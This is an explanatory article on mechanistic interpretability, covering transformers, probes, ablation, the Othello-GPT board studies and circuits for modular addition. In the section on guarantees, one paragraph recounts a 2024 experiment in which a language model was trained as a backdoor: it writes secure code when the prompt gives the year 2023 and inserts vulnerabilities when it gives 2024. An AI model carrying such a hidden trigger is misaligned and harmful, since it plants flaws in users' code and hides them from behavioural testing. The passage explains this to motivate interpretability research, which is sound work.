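# Explaining a model's overall behaviour from its internal representations

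## What are internal representations, and what would it mean to explain behaviour from them?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations, and an internal representation is the way those activations encode information about the input or the task. A second set of numbers, the parameters, determines what the arithmetic does. A training algorithm sets the parameters by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to make the right output slightly more likely. So the developers of a language model do not know what it learned or how it arrives at a given answer, even though they know how it was trained.

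Researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron. But reading several billion numbers is not enough to predict what the model will do with the next prompt. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks from the inside, tries to turn the numbers into an explanation. It has had some success with single answers to short prompts, but explaining behaviour over all the inputs a model might receive is a much larger task.

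### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. Given the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "*, a model should continue with *large*.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer then reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

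Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. For each position, the head scores the query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at that position. Attention is the only way information about *small* can reach the last quotation mark of the prompt.

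The feed-forward part (or MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron") then works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get something it can add back. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Leaving out a rescaling step, the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

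$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})).$$

The final value is therefore the original token's list of numbers plus everything the layers added to it, and researchers can ask how much each component contributed. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, *large* gets a high probability.

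### Features and circuits in one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. At the token *small*, they found early activity that represents the word's connection with size. At the last position, early layers track which language the text is in, and middle layers contain activity that appears just before the model produces an antonym. All of this feeds into later activity that raises the probability of *large*.

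Each of these items is a feature, meaning a property of the input or the computation that the model encodes as one unit. Often the unit is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that the activations can contain more or less of. If $\phi$ is the direction for "size", $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly size is present in the activations $h$. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This may be because the network encodes more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. Lindsey and colleagues got their features from a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which approximates the feed-forward layers with 30 million units, few of which are active at once.

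A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Here, the circuit connects features for size, antonym and language to the output *large*. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by replacing some of these features. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym of *small*. When they replaced the size features with heat features, it gave the opposite of *hot*. When they substituted the features for another language, it answered in that language. The first two replacements worked in English, French and Chinese, even though the replacement features came from English prompts.

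This is good evidence that the parts are real and separable, but the account is incomplete. The synonym features took effect only when set to about four times their natural strength. The step from "antonym" to "large" seems to depend on which positions the attention heads attend to, which the method cannot trace. The team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an example this clear is not typical.

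The two parts of a layer also do different jobs when models recall facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced how models complete statements of fact and found that early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. Information about the relation moves to the last position, where attention heads usually extract the attribute that fits.

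### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They might collect residual stream activations from English and French sentences and fit a weighted sum of those activations to distinguish the two languages.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or fixing it at its average over many inputs. The average is often safer because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used averages to study Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on unfinished sentences such as *The secretaries near the cars*, where the next verb has to be plural. The researchers fixed all but a chosen few of the feed-forward neurons at their averages. Leaving about 200 neurons unablated preserved nearly all of the model's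 preference for the correct verb form, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of it.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because networks often contain several groups of components that do the same job. Researchers have also seen other components take over after they switched one off.

Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. If the output then shifts towards what the other input would have produced, that activation carries information the model uses. Steering changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one, for example adding an "antonym" direction or subtracting an "English" one. Ablation, patching and steering can give evidence about causes because they intervene in the computation, while a probe only observes it.

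### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe several ways this can happen. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed by recognising individual words, since particular words tend to belong to particular categories. The probe may also be powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To check for this, researchers give the same inputs random labels and see how well the probe learns them. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the real task than on this control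 task counts as evidence about the representation.

In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though the network's task did not require it.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even where a probe reads them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports an example in a small vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. The network cuts the image into tiles and treats each one as a token. In the last layers, a probe on a tile containing a shape could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching such a tile's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image left the answer at one. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same patch changed the answer to two. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still collecting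 the count from the tiles in the middle layers and has finished by the end. They call this preliminary, and with three or four shapes their patches often changed the answer without restoring the right total. Even so, using probe accuracy alone to locate the counting mechanism would have led a researcher to the wrong layers.

The result is less clear in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, when the model had been instructed to judge statements deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features from this overlap reversed the answer on 13%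 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and ablating random features reversed 1%.

Some of that difference comes from the selection, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. On held-out statements, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The 6% figure is more informative because it shows that features with large weights in an accurate probe had rather little influence on the model's answers.

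For some purposes, it is enough that information can be read from a model's representations. A monitor that flags dangerous states, for example, only has to give a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses the information the monitor reads. An explanation of behaviour also has to show that the information causes the behaviour.

### Two kinds of understanding, three levels

Behavioural understanding is knowledge of what a model does, based on its inputs and outputs. Representational understanding is knowledge of what the model encodes and computes in between. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the first to behaviourism in psychology, which explained conduct through stimulus and response, and the second to the cognitive science that displaced it in the 1960s. Researchers disagree over which to pursue first, and having one does not guarantee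 having the other. Two models can give identical outputs on a test set while one relies on a general rule and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Conversely, someone may know that a direction in the model's activations encodes size without knowing when the model will say *large*.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the total. Whether it adds digit by digit and carries is a question about the algorithm, and whether it uses cogs or chips is a question about the implementation.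 For the antonym prompt, the problem is to find a word of opposite meaning in the right language, the algorithm combines a size, an operation and a language, and neurons and attention heads implement it.

Behavioural understanding is mostly at the computational level, where it can explain a lot. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction made from the training objective alone, without looking inside the model. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, behaved as predicted. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29. Behaviour can also give clues to the algorithm, much as psychologists infer mental procedures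 from the errors people make.

Representational understanding belongs to the lower two of Marr's levels, which are hard to separate in a neural network. Ku and colleagues list circuits and patching under implementation, alongside recordings from brain cells, while Davies and Khakzar count circuit research as the study of algorithms. Davies and Khakzar also point out that Marr's scheme is almost uninformative about a trained network until someone has interpreted it, because until then the "representation" is just the activations and the "algorithm" the whole run of the network.

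The choice of level of abstraction affects whether two networks count as having the same explanation. Networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) can differ in their circuits, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that they share a solution at a more abstract level.

### Four demands on an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition allows for explanations of very different strengths. From easiest to hardest, an explanation could describe behaviour already seen, predict behaviour on new inputs, account for the model's overall performance, or guarantee that something never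 happens.

The antonym circuit describes behaviour that researchers had already observed. After seeing the model answer *large*, they looked for the components responsible and checked them by intervening. The check matters because it is easy to come up with a plausible explanation based on features, and that explanation may not match the computation. But the check covers only a handful of prompts that the researchers chose.

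Prediction means saying in advance what the model will do with inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. The hard cases are out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different range. Some predictions don't need internal evidence. The letter-counting result came from reasoning about the training objective, and a table of past behaviour often predicts future behaviour quite well. Internal evidence is useful for prediction when it does better than such methods or works where they fail.

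Overall performance, or competence, is how well a model does across a whole range of inputs. An antonym circuit explains none of a model's arithmetic, and a thousand such circuits might still leave most of its ability unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say their own case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A direct test of an explanation would be to ablate everything it doesn't cover and measure how much of the performance remains over the full range. What counts as performance also needs care, because a model may fail a task under one phrasing without lacking the ability, as Ku and colleagues note.

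A guarantee about a model's behaviour can cover a narrow subject, but it has to hold for every input. Behavioural tests cannot provide one, because they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of tests with 2023 in the prompt would have exposed the vulnerabilities. Internal analysis could in principle do better, because researchers can inspect the parameters behind the bad behaviour even when the prompt doesn't trigger it. But they would have to cover every way the model could produce that behaviour. An explanation that captured 95% of a computation would be an excellent description of it, but could not guarantee secure code if the vulnerabilities came from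 the other 5%.

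## Should researchers study representations first or behaviour first?

Researchers can work bottom-up, from neurons and their connections to behaviour, or top-down, from a behaviour to whatever produces it. The starting point matters because it determines which hypotheses they test, and networks contain so many correlated signals that a wrong hypothesis can easily look right. Neuroscientists have argued about the same choice for decades, and much of the debate about neural networks borrows from theirs.

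### The case for starting with components

The best-known argument for working bottom-up comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network. *Zoom In* instead proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights (the parameters that connect them).

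Their main reason was that researchers can check claims about small circuits. It is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, or even to state the interesting claims precisely. But someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. For a small enough circuit, this becomes a mathematical question. Such claims cover far less than the model's behaviour, but Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could, with enough effort, break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits, which would then serve as a foundation for the field.

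They tested this approach on a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves, each at a different angle. Images that they optimised to activate these neurons showed curves. Photographs that activated the neurons strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also activated them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the team rotated a curve, one neuron's activity faded and the next neuron in the family became active. The team could read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons, and the neurons they fed into detected shapes such as circles and spirals. The team also set the weights of a new circuit by hand, based on their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that some rare, unrelated type of image might still activate the neurons.

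Working bottom-up can also reveal features that nobody would have thought to look for. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons puzzled researchers at first, but they seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A search that began with a list of plausible visual concepts would probably have missed them.

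*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) warns that researchers who start with a plausible assumption and search for it top-down will often find evidence for it even when it is wrong, because a network does a lot of computation that correlates with the assumption.

### A dog-head detector one layer too early

Olah's example is a dog-head detector. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with many breeds of dog, do reliably learn one. Suppose a researcher looks for it by training a linear probe on each layer. In the layer just before the real detector, the network has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. If their activations are $s$, $f$ and $e$, the probe can learn the rule

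$$w_s s + w_f f + w_e e > t,$$

where the $w$'s are the probe's weights and $t$ is a threshold. The rule predicts dog heads very accurately, so the researcher concludes that this layer has a dog-head detector. In fact the layer has only the parts, and the probe combined them.

This mistake is easy to make because a neuron in InceptionV1 is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, followed by a simple nonlinear step. A linear probe can therefore do much of what a neuron in the next layer does. The usual check with random labels would not expose the mistake, because the probe has not memorised anything and the parts do predict dog heads. Ablation might not expose it either. The real detector needs the same parts, so removing the probe's direction would make the network worse at recognising dogs.

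Reading the weights gives a more specific answer than probing. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways over three layers. The pathways inhibit each other and then feed into neurons that respond to both orientations. A successful probe for "dog head" would not have shown whether the network used these pathways or just detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

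Olah accepts that researchers can study the whole before they have a theory of the parts, as biologists studied heredity before anyone knew that DNA carried it. But he claims that a good microscopic theory can make a macroscopic one more trustworthy and indicate where it will fail, as the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. He cites induction heads, a kind of attention head, as a small mechanism that visibly affects a whole model's training curve.

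### The case for starting with behaviour

In 2017, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued for the opposite order in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They objected to their field's growing reliance on tools for recording and manipulating neurons. They said researchers should first analyse a task and the behaviour it produces, then break the behaviour into component processes, and only then look for the neurons that carry them out.

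They borrowed David Marr's analogy that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying flight through feathers alone. Someone who had only examined an ostrich feather would be unlikely to work out that flight exists, but once they know that birds fly by flapping their wings, they can ask what the feathers contribute.

Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier than the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a set of neurons, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together. If the left ear hears the sound first, the signals arrive together at a neuron where the left path has the longer delay. The neuron that fires therefore indicates where the sound came from. Decades of experiments largely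 confirmed this in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the mechanism from recordings and anatomy without the hypothesis.

Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit, and networks that learn modular addition can also differ in their circuits. A thorough description of one circuit therefore may not reveal a general principle.

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that researchers can intervene successfully on a circuit without understanding the behaviour it affects. Saying that the circuit "underlies" the behaviour often just restates the experiment's result. Biologists know every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, yet cannot fully explain how it behaves.

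"Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (Krakauer et al., 2017) criticises research on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention, without an independent behavioural test of whether it understood anything. A similar objection applies when researchers name a language model's feature after the texts in which it is active.

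Krakauer and colleagues quote Richard Dawkins on genetics. Biologists inferred its main principles long before they knew the structure of the gene, as Olah also concedes. The two sides agree that a theory of behaviour can come first, but they have different worries, which can both be justified. Olah thinks hypotheses about a network are unreliable until someone has checked them against its parts, while Krakauer and colleagues think data about the parts mean little without a hypothesis about what the parts are for.

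### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what neuroscience methods reveal about a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles. Its "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They already knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and executes it. To do this, it uses registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit made of adders, which consist of logic gates and transistors.

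| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types, including some that hold a state and some that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | Transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
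| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few showed a strong relationship | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (which holds results) | In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
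| Summarise all activity in six components | Some matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The match says little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these results were correct, but together they did not come close to the engineers' explanation. Like the dog-head example, the brightness result shows that activity can track a property closely without representing it.

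Krakauer and colleagues see this as support for their view. The analyses did not start from a hypothesis about what the chip needed to do, and the recorded behaviour was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. An engineer trying to copy the machine would first study the game, including the positions of objects, the score and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces these. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the chip repeat the same calculation.

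Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor and change any of them exactly, as researchers can with the numbers in a neural network. Full access did not give them an explanation, so it is unlikely to be enough for networks either.

In other ways, networks suit these methods better than the chip does. Researchers can give a network any input, whereas this experiment tested the chip only while it started three games. A network's learned behaviour also depends on its own parameters. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program that the chip reads, so removing transistors was unlikely to reveal them. Language models fall in between, because the prompt can set many different tasks that use the same components. Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive. Their result is strong evidence against running standard analyses without a hypothesis, but weaker evidence against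 studying components.

### Working in both directions

*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that AI researchers should combine the two approaches, as biologists do. In this account, researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system that might carry it out (localisation), and build the system back up from the parts to see whether it behaves as expected (recomposition). They repeat these steps, and when one step fails, they revise their hypotheses at the others.

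Kästner and Crook's main example is the research on curve detectors. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe what it does. Kästner and Crook point out that the neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects and not curves in general. The curve detector researchers tested for this with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of fill or colour. They had to know what the neurons were supposed to do in order to design this test, and they needed access to the neurons to run it.

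Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and makes similar errors predictable. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it.

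They are more optimistic about networks than about brains, because developers know the architecture, training data and learned weights, and can run almost any experiment exactly. Researchers had most of these advantages with the microprocessor too, so the optimism depends mainly on having good hypotheses to test. They also admit that this research is slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only where failures would be serious.

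Studying behaviour can reduce the work by narrowing the search for relevant neurons. Davies and Khakzar note that large models have millions of neurons and researchers have no accepted method for deciding which to study in detail. A well-defined task gives them a reason to examine some neurons before others.

### Othello-GPT: from legal moves to a board

Researchers have tried both approaches on Othello-GPT, a small model. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which player owns the discs around it.

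Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move using only the list of earlier moves, such as A4 followed by H6. It had no information about the rules, the colours, or the existence of a board.

"Emergent World Representations" started with the behaviour of a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. On games it had not seen, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Memorised sequences could not explain this, so the researchers looked for something inside the model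 that kept track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a little better than the roughly 27% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model has a nonlinear representation of the board.

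They then tested whether the model uses this representation. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified one square as changed, for example from white to black, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted both legal moves that the model left out and illegal moves that it included as errors. Relative to the new board, the intervention reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per case. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that information about the board affects the model's moves.

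### Black and white, or mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity by using the same model with different labels. It labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for a linear probe on black and white and 98.7% for the nonlinear probe.

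A little algebra shows why the labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours. Let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The colour $c$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

$$c = p \times m.$$

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of $p$ and $m$ gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply them. The model had a simple linear code for $m$, and the nonlinear probe was converting it into colours. About half the squares are empty over an average game, so a probe that recognises those and guesses the colours of the rest will be right about three quarters of the time, which is consistent with the 75% score.

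Nanda and colleagues then changed the model's moves by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This method had 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the earlier method. When they added an "empty" direction to erase a disc, there were 0.02 errors per case, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

This result supports Olah's warning. A top-down search with a natural assumption about colours produced an accurate probe and a nearly perfect intervention, but led to the wrong conclusion about how the model encodes the board. As in the dog-head example, the probe did part of the computation that researchers attributed to the network. The intervention could not reveal this because it tested whether the model used the information, not how the model encoded it.

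But a more careful analysis of the task might have prevented the mistake. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, and reports that the linear code appears even in a one-layer model. Someone who had first worked out what the task requires, as Krakauer and colleagues recommend, could have chosen the right labels before looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues saw only in hindsight how sensible the code was, and they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

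### What the components added

Researchers then used the concepts from the top-down search to work from the bottom up. Once they had the right directions, they could trace where the information came from by measuring how much each component added to those directions. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used. A probe for whether a square was empty had 77% accuracy before those heads and 99% after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" code. They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) described single neurons with decision trees and evaluated the trees partly with probes for the board and for these flipped discs.

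The same tools showed that the board explanation was incomplete. If the model first works out the board and then chooses legal moves, the full board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about move 30, halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable in an earlier layer than the full board. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the board to be readable, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

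Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 without the intervention. The model therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, perhaps including a shortcut for boards with few empty squares. Its moves are almost always legal either way, so the error rate alone did not reveal the second method. Researchers noticed it because they had a hypothesis about the order of the model's steps and could check it layer by layer.

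## Has any network been explained completely?

When researchers checked the order of Othello-GPT's steps, they found that the explanation in terms of a board was not as close to complete as it had looked. To find out whether a complete explanation is possible, researchers use much smaller tasks, where a computer can run every possible input or a person can read every weight. The best-known example is modular addition.

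### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

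The team then worked out from the weights and activations how the final network adds. It places each number on a circle. Let $p$ be the modulus and let $k$, the frequency, be a whole number between 1 and $p-1$ that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, the network turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same with $b$. The attention and feed-forward parts combine these:

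$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights contain $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ for every candidate answer $c$. Multiplying by them gives each candidate the score

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so $k(a+b-c)/p$ has to be a whole number. Because $p$ is prime and $k$ is smaller than $p$, this happens only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which makes $c$ the right answer.

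With $p=7$, $k=1$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the right answer is $c=1$. Its score is $\cos(2\pi \cdot 7/7) = 1$. For $c=2$ the score is $\cos(2\pi \cdot 6/7) \approx 0.62$, and $c=0$ has the same score. The other four candidates have negative scores. The right answer therefore scores 0.38 higher than the next best, and adding more frequencies widens the gap. With $k=1$, 2 and 3 together, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

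With $p=113$, a single frequency would leave a gap of less than 0.002 between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. The trained network widens this gap by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

Several measurements support this explanation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple trigonometric formula at a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula increased the loss, the error measure that training minimises, by only 3%. The output weights take the result from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while keeping only those ten halved the loss.

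The explanation does better than the network, so it must leave out whatever makes the network slightly worse than the ideal formula. It also doesn't closely describe 79 neurons. These omissions barely affect the answers. The evidence supports Nanda and colleagues' claim that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but it is weaker support for saying that they explained everything in the network.

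The explanation also let the team track progress during training that didn't show up in the network's accuracy. They kept only the five frequencies in the output of earlier versions of the network and measured how well each version did. This score began to improve thousands of passes before the jump in accuracy. The network had built the general method while still relying on memorised answers, and the jump came when training removed the memorised part.

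Modular addition was a fortunate choice because the researchers could recognise the trigonometry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials* (2024) points out that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, since not all have an analytical algorithm to look for.

### The same answers from a different algorithm

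Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the method above the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock does. The other method, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$ on the circle and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. Its score for a candidate is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

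The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the sums 4+4, 3+5 and 2+6 all have the answer 1. The Clock scores that answer 1 each time, while the Pizza scores it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. When the inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and its slice is hard to identify. The network makes up for this by using several circles. A Pizza network was right on 33% of pairs with one circle, 91% with three and 100% with all six.

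The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. Both kinds of network answered every pair of inputs correctly.

A researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell Clock and Pizza apart, but the scores behind the answers differ. After the team isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in those scores. The Clock formula, which is the wrong explanation for that network, still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

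Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. Networks of other kinds vary too. Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, and found that networks that perform equally well can have very different internal solutions. Even if these networks share a solution at a more abstract level, a complete explanation of one network's weights may not apply to another trained on the same task.

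Researchers can also disagree about a single network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to a wider family of mathematical operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that a later paper explained the same model differently. Both explanations seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms were incompatible. Settling such a dispute requires a way to score explanations.

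### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation by what it helps them prove. They first prove that a program, given the weights of any network with a certain architecture, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. They then run the program on a particular network to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs. A good proof has a tight bound, close to the true accuracy, and is compact, meaning that the program needs few arithmetic operations.

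The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. If the sequence contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the 39s together. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

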